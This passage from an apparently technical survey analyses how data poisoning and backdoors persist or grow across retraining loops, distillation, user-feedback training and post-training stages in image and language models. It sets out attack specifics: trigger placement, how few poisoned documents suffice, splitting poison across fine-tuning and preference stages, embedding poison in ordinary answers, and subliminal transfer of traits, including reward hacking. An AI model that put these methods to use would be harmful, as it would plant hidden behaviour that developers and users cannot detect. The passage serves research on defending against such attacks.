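The FID returned to the level of the original model. Bohacek and Farid write that the CLIP score almost recovered too, but they report a mean of 27.3, compared with 35.1 originally. The scores also varied more from picture to picture, and some faces still had visible artefacts. The training data in these rounds contained no generated pictures, so the remaining damage must have persisted through the model's parameters. Cleaning the data did not fully repair the model, and a developer who checked only the FID would have missed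 this.

### What later studies add

The CLIP score rose instead in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2025), which retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for ten rounds on its own pictures for a fixed set of captions. Diversity fell four times as fast as in a control retrained on real pictures. The score rose because the model was dropping background details that the captions did not mention, which made the pictures match their captions better. A developer therefore can't rely on either a rise or a fall in this score to tell whether a model is degrading.

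Hu and colleagues also ran a control in which they retrained the model every round on pictures from the original model. The model drifted in similar ways, but less. So training on generated pictures causes some of the damage by itself, and feeding each new model's output back into training makes it worse.

The colours became more saturated with each round of retraining, and pictures of people in ten occupations increasingly showed women, although the training captions did not mention gender. When the researchers reduced the saturation after every round, the gender shift reversed for most occupations. An assessor who saw only the gender shift might suspect poisoning. To distinguish poisoning from the effects of retraining alone, a test of an attack needs a control loop with the same settings and no attacker.

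*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes another change in diffusion models, which increasingly copy their training pictures and produce fewer new ones as the generated training data becomes less varied. Selecting more varied data reduced this copying. Copying could push the carry-over ratio for poison towards 1, because a model that reproduces individual pictures would also reproduce the poisoned ones.

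Other researchers have tried to prevent collapse by changing how the model trains and generates. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) summarises one such method, ReDiFine, for text-to-image models that repeatedly train on their own pictures. ReDiFine omits some captions during training and varies how strongly captions steer generation.

The newer experiments on human selection also include no attacker. Wei and colleagues repeated one of their settings three times and got consistent results, whereas the random label flips in the earlier study gave different results each time. Tests of noisy or malicious selection probably need more repeats than tests of honest selection.

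### Poison that changes only a correlation

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* tests an attack that leaves the frequency of each individual feature unchanged. Its main example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and associates high cheekbones with being male. The following shares are for the strongest possible version of the attack.

| | Women, before → after | Men, before → after |
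|---|---|---|
| Without high cheekbones | 26% → 55% | 29% → 0% |
| With high cheekbones | 32% → 3% | 13% → 42% |

Men still make up 42% of the pictures, and 45% of the people in them still have high cheekbones. Someone who checks each feature separately would find nothing wrong, but almost everyone with high cheekbones is now a man.

More generally, let $a$ and $d$ be the shares of pictures with neither feature and with both, and $b$ and $c$ the shares with only one. The attack adds $\delta$ to $a$ and $d$ and subtracts it from $b$ and $c$, so every row and column total stays the same. The correlation between the features is $ad - bc$ divided by a number that depends only on those totals. Since the four shares sum to 1,

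$$(a+\delta)(d+\delta) - (b-\delta)(c-\delta) = ad - bc + \delta.$$

The correlation therefore changes in proportion to $\delta$. In the example it rises from −0.25 to about 0.94. To achieve this, the attacker has to replace 70,170 of the 121,599 training pictures, or 58%.

The researchers tested a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. The average correlation between cheekbones and sex in the generated pictures rose from −0.135 to 0.440 with the GAN and from −0.063 to 0.161 with the diffusion model. The frequencies of the two features did not change significantly.

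Smaller attacks also worked. In a test with the GAN and a different pair of features, an open mouth and lipstick, the effect was statistically significant once the attacker controlled 10% of the data. Poisoning sometimes affected picture quality. FID differed significantly between clean and poisoned models in three of the six main comparisons, and in one of those it was better after poisoning. The researchers argue that a real developer would have no clean models to compare with.

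All of these experiments cover a single generation. The mixing recursion can suggest what would happen later, with one adjustment. It should track the correlation instead of the share of poisoned pictures, because any individual man with high cheekbones is a perfectly ordinary picture. If feature frequencies stay the same everywhere, the correlation in a blend of datasets is the weighted average of their correlations. Let $C_t$ be the correlation in round $t$'s training data and $\rho$ the fraction of it that the model reproduces. Then

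$$C_{t+1} = (1-s)\,C_{external} + s\rho\,C_t.$$

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of $\rho$. The clean CelebA data has a correlation of −0.25. The GAN trained on it reproduced 54% of that correlation, and the diffusion model 25%. The strongest attack shifts the correlation in the training data by about 1.18, of which the poisoned GAN reproduced 49% and the poisoned diffusion model 19%. These last two percentages are right only if the tested models received the full attack. That is uncertain because the replacements came from a separate set with only about 5,000 pictures of men with high cheekbones, and the full attack needs 35,000 unless pictures are repeated.

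These estimates may also be too low, because a classifier labelled the generated pictures, and its mistakes weaken the measured correlation even if the generator reproduces it perfectly. The predictions below therefore include $\rho = 1$. All percentages are relative to the shift in the original poisoned dataset.

| $\rho$ | $s$ | One-time attack: shift left in the training data after three rounds | Same poisoned dataset reused every round: long-run shift in the training data |
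|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (diffusion model) | 50% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 0.19 (diffusion model) | 90% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 0.49 (GAN) | 50% | 1.5% | 66% |
| 0.49 (GAN) | 90% | 9% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 73% | 100% |

If the low estimates are right, a one-time attack fades within a few rounds, and a high share of self-generated data weakens even a continuing attack. But genuine correlations would weaken just as quickly, so the model would lose real structure along with the poison. If the low estimates mostly reflect classifier errors, the false correlation could last for many rounds. Measuring the same correlation in real pictures with the same classifier would help distinguish the two explanations. The recursion also assumes that feature frequencies stay fixed, which may not hold, since the gender balance drifted in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

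### Poison that the model exaggerates

Image generators can also produce poisoned images at a higher rate than they occur in the training data. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) added a visible pattern to training pictures of other objects and captioned them as garbage trucks. These pictures made up 10% of the dataset. When the researchers prompted the trained model for garbage trucks, 73.4% of the results contained the pattern. In 19.4% of the results, the pattern appeared with actual garbage trucks, a combination that never occurred in the training data. For other captions, the FID was almost the same as for a clean model.

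The increase from 10% to 73.4% overstates the carry-over ratio. The dataset has ten classes of similar size, so about half of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks already had the pattern. Therefore, $\rho$ for this caption is about $73.4/50$, or 1.5. Pan and colleagues found that the model exaggerated the pattern at every poisoning level they tested, from 1% to 20% of the dataset.

They trained only one generation. In a loop that reuses each picture with the caption that produced it, a ratio of about 1.5 would let a single injection grow if more than about 68% of the data for that caption were self-generated, since $0.68 \times 1.47 \approx 1$. But the ratio might be different while the pattern is still rare. This poison appears in response to ordinary requests, without the unusual phrase that some backdoors need, so a developer who generates training data in the normal way would keep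 reproducing it.

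## Testing the prediction with language models

A simulated model generates its next training set by drawing samples, but a language model usually writes its training text in response to prompts. Poison therefore reaches the next round only if the prompts trigger it. For example, a model that praises one company whenever someone asks for a recommendation can still produce a large, clean training set by answering questions about cooking.

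Suppose a fraction $q$ of the prompts could elicit the poison, and the model gives a poisoned answer to a fraction $a$ of those. The poison share of the generated data is then $qa$. If the model's own training data had a poison share of $m$, the carry-over ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{qa}{m}.$$

The attacker can influence $a$ and $m$, but the developer usually chooses the prompts and therefore $q$. With $q = 0.24\%$ and $a = 1$, the generated data is 0.24% poisoned whether the attacker poisoned 2% of the original data or 40%. $\rho$ is 0.12 in the first case and 0.006 in the second, so it is far from constant here.

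A low $\rho$ in the first round also doesn't guarantee that the poison will die out. Under replacement, the next model in this example trains on data with 0.24% poison, but all the answers on the affected topic are poisoned. If it learns to answer those prompts the same way, the share stays at 0.24% and $\rho$ rises to 1. Whether it learns this may depend on the dataset's size, since 0.24% is 12 answers out of 5,000 but 2,400 out of a million.

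### How much ordinary poison a language model passes on

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* measured carry-over with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. The model was fine-tuned on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, and then answered other questions from the same collections.

In three of their scenarios, the poison was a claim: an insult to a politician, a false value for the mathematical constant *e*, or a statement that one technology company is the best. The other three used backdoors meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, respond negatively or refuse to help when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers tried five published backdoor methods in each of these three scenarios.

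Most of this poison worked on the first model. Depending on the form of the poison, the model gave the false value of *e* in 84% or 100% of tests, and 13 of the 15 backdoors succeeded more than 80% of the time. But the claim about the company succeeded at most 5% of the time. The model had barely learned this claim, so its near absence from the generated text is weak evidence of how prompts filter poison.

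In the main test, less than 0.1% of answers were poisoned. Dividing this by the 2% in the training data gives a $\rho$ of at most 0.05. In the detailed results, however, 9 of the 21 combinations of scenario and method exceed 0.1%. The highest figure, 1.1%, was for the false value of *e* and gives a $\rho$ of 0.55.

| Scenario | Ordinary poison: share of generated answers | $\rho$ | Embedded poison: share of generated answers | $\rho$ |
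|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to a politician | 0–0.20% | 0–0.10 | 1.3–86% | 0.65–43 |
| False value of *e* | 0.22–1.10% | 0.11–0.55 | 0.16–62% | 0.08–31 |
| Praise for a company | 0.02–0.06% | 0.01–0.03 | 0.36–88% | 0.18–44 |
| Backdoor: harmful requests | 0–0.12% | 0–0.06 | 22–67% | 11–33 |
| Backdoor: negative responses | 0–0.45% | 0–0.23 | 53–66% | 26–33 |
| Backdoor: refusals | 0–0.40% | 0–0.20 | 26–64% | 13–32 |

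To explain the low shares of ordinary poison, the researchers examined about 4.3 million prompts from three public collections. Between 0.00% and 0.24% of the prompts were related to the poison, depending on the topic and the collection.

This explanation probably accounts for most of the result, but it fits the false value of *e* less well. The collection of reasoning problems used for that scenario had the lowest share of related prompts, 0.00% after rounding, yet the scenario had the highest share of ordinary poison. This may be because *e* can come up while a model is solving a problem that never mentions it. Counting prompts by topic would then underestimate $q$, and an assessor would do better to count poisoned answers.

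The argument also assumes that the attacker has no influence over the prompts. Some developers collect prompts from real users, and an attacker can be one of them.

### Poison embedded in ordinary answers

The researchers then tested poison that doesn't depend on a matching prompt. They placed it inside otherwise normal answers on unrelated subjects, so a request for a travel plan or a short story could elicit it. This raises $q$ from a fraction of a percent of prompts to almost all of them.

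As before, 2% of the training data was poisoned. In many settings, including 13 of the 15 combinations of backdoor method and scenario, more than half of the generated answers contained the poison, so $\rho$ was above 25 in those settings. The results depended heavily on how the poison was embedded, and for a few versions it appeared in less than 2% of the answers.

At $\rho = 25$, a single injection can grow in a mixing loop if more than 4% of each round's data is self-generated. But $\rho$ must fall as the poison spreads, because once half of the training data carries the poison, the model can at most double that share, which limits $\rho$ to 2. The recursion can predict that such poison will spread, but not the share at which it will settle.

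The ratio is surprisingly high. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would put the poison in about 2% of its answers, however well the attacker had hidden it. The researchers argue that the poison is most likely to appear where it is hard to predict how a sentence would normally continue. That may explain why some placements work better than others, but it does not explain a 25-fold increase. The researchers reported error bars for only some of their experiments because repeating the large ones would have cost too much. Ratios above 25 are evidence that strong amplification is possible, but other models and datasets may give very different numbers.

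Training on a poisoned answer also doesn't always teach the next model what the attacker wants. The researchers counted every answer that contained the planted text, but in some of their published examples the model immediately contradicted it. One answer gives the false value of *e* and then explains that this is the value of pi. Embedding also weakened some backdoors in the first model. Negative responses and refusals appeared in 19% to 64% of tests with a trigger, whereas most ordinary backdoors had worked in more than 95%.

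### Five generations of retraining

In an appendix, the researchers fine-tuned each new model on text from the previous one and measured how often the attack succeeded over five generations, counting the model trained on the original poisoned data as the first. They don't mention adding fresh external data, so this appears to be a replacement loop with a single injection.

The success rate of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first generation, while that of embedded poison remained stable and in some cases rose. The researchers plot these rates without giving numerical values, but they describe success on downstream models as similar to success on the first poisoned model.

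Both outcomes agree with the direction of the prediction. The sharp drop suggests that the few poisoned answers left after the first round were not enough to sustain ordinary poison, at least in datasets of this size. A developer with millions of examples might see a slower decline. The appendix doesn't specify whether each generation started from the original model or from the previous one, so some of the persistence may be due to parameters carried over between generations. It also reports no test of whether clean external data would have stopped the embedded poison.

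### Backdoors passed from a teacher to a student

Most other experiments with language models test only one step. Those closest to a round of retraining use distillation, but they don't go on to train another model on the student's output.

The student can train on text sampled from the teacher, or it can learn to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible next tokens. The second method gives the student much more information, because sampled text contains only the tokens that were drawn. Suppose a teacher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing an ordinary request. A set of 3,000 sampled answers would contain no refusals about three quarters of the time, but a student that matches probabilities trains on that small chance of refusal in every answer.

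In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods. They planted backdoors in teacher models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, so that a trigger made the teachers refuse almost every request. They then trained student models of the same size or smaller on 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 number sequences, none of which contained examples of the backdoor.

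Averaged over four triggers and both kinds of material, students trained on sampled text refused 1.7% of requests that contained a trigger. That is slightly less than the 2.2% for the same models before distillation. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.5%. The strongest transfer came from ordinary questions and a trigger made of common words, which could appear separately in those questions:

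| Student | Before distillation | Trained on sampled answers | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 0% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

Some hidden properties can still pass through sampled text. In the same study, knowledge of test questions passed on even through number sequences. Most of the results come from a single training run each, although the gap between the two methods is large and appears in all four students.

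The measured success rate also depends on how refusals are detected. The students that had picked up the backdoor worded their refusals differently, and none produced the exact sentence that the teacher had learned. Searching for that sentence would have given a success rate of 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues instead used another language model to recognise refusals, and it agreed with human judgement on 98% of a sample of 50 answers.

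### Triggers that change during distillation

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the prompts do contain the trigger, which could happen if an attacker influences one of the sources of prompts. Their teacher models refused to help whenever a rare two-letter string appeared in a request. The researchers distilled teachers from three model families into smaller students, using 3,000 prompts, of which 150 (5%) contained the trigger. The students learned from both the sampled answers and the probabilities.

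They also tested the models with six other two-letter strings. A perfectly selective backdoor responds only to the real trigger. In each row below, the rates are averages over three teachers, each with one student.

| Model family and trigger position | Teacher refuses: real trigger / other strings | Student refuses: real trigger / other strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 96.3% / 51.4% | 16.1% / 18.6% |
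| Qwen, end of request | 99.5% / 99.0% | 95.0% / 43.7% |
| Llama, random position | 99.5% / 38.3% | 47.4% / 28.4% |
| Llama, end of request | 100% / 70.6% | 96.9% / 5.8% |
| Gemma, random position | 99.9% / 14.1% | 79.2% / 25.5% |
| Gemma, end of request | 99.7% / 13.1% | 97.4% / 16.9% |

With the trigger at the end of the request, almost all of the backdoor's effect survived, and in Qwen and Llama the backdoor became more precise. With the trigger in random positions, the students were less selective than their teachers in all nine pairs, for different reasons. The Qwen students hardly learned the backdoor. The Gemma students learned it but also refused more often when given the wrong string.

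Distillation could also change where in a request the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also refused 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle, but their students did so only 10% to 14% of the time. An assessor who tested the students only with the trigger in the middle would conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor, although it still worked at least 85% of the time with the trigger at the end.

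The carry-over ratio doesn't capture such changes, because it counts poison as if every copy were the same. Over several rounds, a backdoor could broaden until users notice it or narrow until the assessor's tests miss it. Nobody can tell from a single step whether these changes would continue.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with human-written answers, plus the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor nearly as well as the distilled students, so the 150 examples were enough to teach them. The Qwen students, which were the smallest, did not learn it this way and refused only about 10% of triggered requests. They refused 62% when trained on the teacher's sampled answers, and 95% when they also matched the teacher's probabilities. Sampled text can therefore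 carry a backdoor quite effectively if the data includes triggered prompts.

In the Qwen tests with the trigger at the end, 60 triggered prompts (2%) had almost no selective effect, while 150 (5%) produced a strong one. Doubling the number to 300 changed little. In all three model families, students trained without triggered prompts showed no selective response to the trigger.

This last result seems to contradict Mansurov and colleagues, whose students picked up backdoors from probabilities without seeing a triggered prompt. But Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal, and by a similar measure the students of Mansurov and colleagues would also have scored 0%. However, Mansurov and colleagues did not report tests with other unusual strings, so some of their students may have learned to refuse odd-looking requests in general. The two studies also used different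 triggers and models, and only a test that combines both kinds of measurement could resolve the apparent contradiction.

### The same dependence on queries in image classifiers

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify photographs. Although these are not generative models, the experiments clearly show the role of the student's queries. The researchers planted backdoors in teachers, then trained students on clean pictures labelled with the teachers' probabilities.

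Four established attacks, which add an artificial pattern to pictures, succeeded at least 96% of the time on the teachers and less than 1% of the time on the students. Matching a teacher's probabilities is evidently not always enough to pass on a backdoor. The students could not learn how the teachers responded to the patterns, because the clean pictures never contained them.

Lee and colleagues then based the backdoor on a visual feature that occurs naturally in many photographs. They took 3% or 5% of the teacher's training pictures, all with this feature, and changed their labels but not the pictures. The clean pictures used to train the students now regularly contained the feature, paired with the teacher's wrong response to it. The attack succeeded on 95% to 99% of the students' test pictures.

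The choice of queries could still stop the attack. In one test, the students learned from pictures of only 50 types of object. The attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time if these included the class that the attacker wanted the model to output, but never if the developer left that class out. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same. In a language model, a trigger that occurs in ordinary prompts would be the equivalent of a common visual feature. For such a trigger, $q$ is not close to zero, and the developer's clean prompts would keep eliciting the poison.

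### Poisoning through user feedback

Many services let users rate answers and later train on the ratings. The theory of malicious selectors assumes that attackers choose among outputs the model would produce anyway. With a chatbot, attackers can also write the prompts, which removes one of their main difficulties, having to wait for a rare output before they can reward it.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack by someone who can only send prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompted the model to choose roughly at random between a normal answer and a poisoned one, then rewarded the poisoned one. In preliminary tests, three language models gave the poisoned answer between 43% and 68% of the time, so the attacker had many chances to reward it.

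The researchers then trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. In one test, the model chose between a true and a false answer, and in the other, it answered freely.

| Target | Forced choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to 65% | No effect |
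| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No effect |
| Insecure computer code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

In the tests with invented facts and false news, the model often picked the false statement from a list of two, but it did not produce the statement when simply asked about the subject (last column). This was still true when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, the false statement appeared in 16% of the free answers.

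In a retraining loop, the free answers matter most because the next model may train on them. False facts that appear only in a forced choice have a $\rho$ close to zero. Insecure code is a more serious problem because ordinary programming requests elicit it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it assert something new.

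In a control experiment, the researchers put the false facts directly into the training data as highly rated answers to ordinary questions, and the model repeated them in 93% of its free answers. Training on ratings can therefore teach a model new claims. The attacker's artificial prompts seem to have tied the claims to an unusual context, so the model did not carry them over to ordinary questions.

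The training method may matter too. The main experiments used a method that learns from individual answers rated good or bad. The researchers repeated the test on invented facts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They call the results comparable, but report only 11% for forced choices and 5% for free answers.

Each of these experiments covers a single update. In a real loop, attackers could return after each update and check whether the poisoned answer had become easier to elicit. That could strengthen the attack with each round, but Hillel and colleagues did not test it.

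### Poison across successive training stages

Developers normally fine-tune a language model on example answers and then train it on human preferences, often with data from different sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a backdoor as one model goes through two or three such stages. They did not train a successor on the finished model's output, so their experiments don't form a retraining loop. They do show how poison can persist in the parameters, as it might in a loop where each round continues from the previous checkpoint.

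The experiments used Llama 3 and three sizes of Qwen. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase appeared. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusals to harmful requests, and poisoning 90 of these (2%) was enough to give the backdoor a success rate above 90%.

Clean preference training then brought the rate down to almost zero, whether it used DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model. A developer who tested the finished model would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

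But when the preference data were also poisoned, the earlier poison made a difference. The smallest Qwen model gave these results with DPO:

| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Success rate after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poison between the stages is more effective than putting it all in one. However, the percentages refer to different datasets, which complicates the comparison. For example, 0.5% of the refusal examples is only about 22 examples. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is also modest.

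The results with reinforcement learning are better evidence that the first backdoor had remained in the model. Poisoning either 5% of the preference data or the fine-tuning data had almost no effect alone, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, though the smallest one was resistant. Sanderson and colleagues therefore describe clean preference training as deactivating the backdoor without removing it.

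Reactivation seems to work best if both stages use the same trigger. When the researchers gave each stage its own trigger, the later attack did little to reactivate the earlier one. They scored Llama's answers to harmful requests with a clean reward model, which gave lower scores to more harmful answers. After DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the trigger from fine-tuning and −5.23 with the trigger from the preference data. The original backdoor also largely failed to return if clean DPO came between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned reinforcement learning.

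If each round continues training from the previous checkpoint, a success rate of zero after one clean round is therefore weak evidence that the poison is gone, because a small injection in a later round might bring it back.

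## When the share of poisoned data is a poor guide to its effect

The recursion for $m$ tracks the fraction of training data that carries the poison. Measuring harm by that fraction assumes that diluting the poison weakens it and that someone can identify the poisoned items. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

### A fixed number of documents

Developers train larger models on more data, so attacks would get harder as models grew if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of that data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They considered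 an attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean data.

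Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in these runs, so larger models may have learned more from each example, which would offset the dilution. For the two smallest sizes, the researchers also varied the amount of data separately, but only over a fourfold range. They also took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it a little further with poison shares between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

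These experiments did not include a retraining loop. In the closest test, the researchers kept training the 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

If a similar threshold applies in loops, it changes the earlier predictions for accumulation. When a model rarely reproduces its poison, doubling the pool roughly halves the poison share but leaves every original poisoned document in the pool. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, a model trained from scratch on the whole pool would learn the backdoor no matter how much clean data the developer had added. Training on a fixed-size random subset would help more, because the number of poisoned documents in the subset falls along with their share.

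In a mixing loop, a threshold could make poison vanish suddenly. Suppose each round has a million documents, an attacker poisons 1,000 of them in the first round only, and $s\rho = 0.45$. The recursion gives 450 poisoned documents in the second round, about 200 in the third and 91 in the fourth. With so few, the next model might not learn the backdoor at all, and its output would then contain no poison. With ten million documents per round and the same initial share, the number of poisoned documents would stay above 250 for three rounds longer. Souly and colleagues did not test either prediction.

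### General quality and the share of poison

For attacks that make a model worse at everything, the share of poisoned data still matters. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of language models that were identical except that one had part of its training data corrupted. The corruption increased perplexity on clean text, and the relative increase was roughly proportional to a power of the poison share $\varepsilon$.

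Surprisingly, the exponents in Halder and colleagues' language models were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Theory suggests an exponent of 2. Training on clean data brings a model to a minimum of its error, where small changes in the parameters have little effect, so if a small amount of poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, the error should grow as $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove that this normally happens when the training objective depends smoothly on $\varepsilon$.

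To explain how this could happen, they solve a simpler model, a linear regression on data with rare, extreme examples. The chance that an example's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-\kappa}$, so a smaller $\kappa$ means more extremes. The learner clips everything above a level $\tau$. Clipping too low discards useful clean examples, and clipping too high gives the poison more influence. The best compromise depends on how much data there is for each parameter, and a rough argument gives both of the exponents they derive:

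- **Data and parameters grow in proportion.** Each parameter depends on only a few examples. A fraction of parameters proportional to $\varepsilon$ is hit by poison, with a squared error of about $\tau^2$ each, while clipping damages a fraction $\tau^{-\kappa}$. Setting $\varepsilon\tau^2 = \tau^{-\kappa}$ gives an error of $\varepsilon^{\kappa/(\kappa+2)}$.
- **Data are plentiful for every parameter.** Poison shifts every estimate by about $\varepsilon\tau$, and clipping shifts it by about $\tau^{-(\kappa-1)}$. Setting these equal and squaring the result gives $\varepsilon^{2-2/\kappa}$.

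For $\kappa = 3$, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33. The following table shows what happens in each theory if a corpus grows tenfold, from 26 billion to 260 billion tokens.

| The attacker's poison | Gibberish backdoor, if the number of documents matters | Loss of general quality, if the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 250 documents | Still works | Falls about 4-fold (exponent 0.6), 22-fold (1.33) or 100-fold (2) |
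| Stays at 0.00016%, so rises from 25 to 250 documents | Starts to work | Stays about the same |

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of harm. At such tiny shares, the loss of general quality would be negligible, and Halder and colleagues tested much larger shares. They also trained each model only once, so we don't yet know whether their exponents hold across rounds of retraining. If they do, an exponent of 0.6 means that removing 90% of the poison leaves a quarter of the damage.

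### Clean data that strengthens poison

Adding clean data can even make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction to use German, which cut the poisoned share of the data from 100% to under 5%. A model trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the control questions.

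They found the same pattern in three other settings:

| Poisoned examples | Effect when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72% |
| Outdated bird names given to "Michael" | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a test, under a prompt that asks for this | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
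| Digits 0–4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Labels other patched digits 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The longer training runs do not explain the German result. Training on the poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4%. In the third setting, all datasets had 970 examples, so the mixture with 20% poison contained a fifth as many poisoned examples as the all-poison dataset. However, the mixture's 15.7% rate of misaligned answers is the highest reached during training, and the original model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time.

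Clean data can help the attacker by separating two features that always occur together in the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task. Without clean data, the model can associate German with either feature. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it tends to rely on the task, which is more prominent. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears in the answers. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature.

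They illustrate this with a regression that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

$q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists associating the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean examples gives 37%, and adding 100,000 gives 76%. Adding unrelated clean data ($q = 0$) leaves the figure at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise the figure above about 6%.

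The experiments broadly agree with the regression. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. Removing the names from the training data also eliminated them in all nine settings tested. With 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. But the regression does not explain why another model, Gemma 3, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean ones.

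The effect also doesn't contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples. Their pretraining data always included plenty of ordinary text without the trigger, and their fine-tuning data contained one refusal without the trigger for every poisoned example. Their data therefore already contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

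A retraining loop could supply this contrast by itself. In the experiments with number lists and misaligned answers, the clean examples were the original model's own output on similar tasks. In the recursion, such output dilutes the poison, but it could instead activate poison that had looked harmless. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and tested only one round of training, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would survive in the next model.

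### Traits without visible content

The German number lists are an example of *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. A developer tells a teacher model that it loves cats and has it continue number sequences. A filter keeps only correctly formatted numbers. A student model trained on the remaining sequences names the cat as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

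Such data has a poison share of zero by any visible measure, so the recursion's prediction is also zero. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that unrelated data can also transmit more complex properties, including a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack in a simulated environment. These transfers depended strongly on the exact setup, which may help explain why the backdoors in the earlier distillation experiments did not pass through sampled numbers.

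A trait usually passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that when they do, a small enough training step towards the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the data. But *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof covers only one step, and real training takes many.

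Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more concrete explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift. Reversing the student's shift along this direction removed more than half of the trait's effect. Different models represent concepts differently, so a direction that helps one model predict the teacher's numbers may not help another. In a retraining loop, a model's own successors are therefore more exposed than unrelated models trained on the same data.

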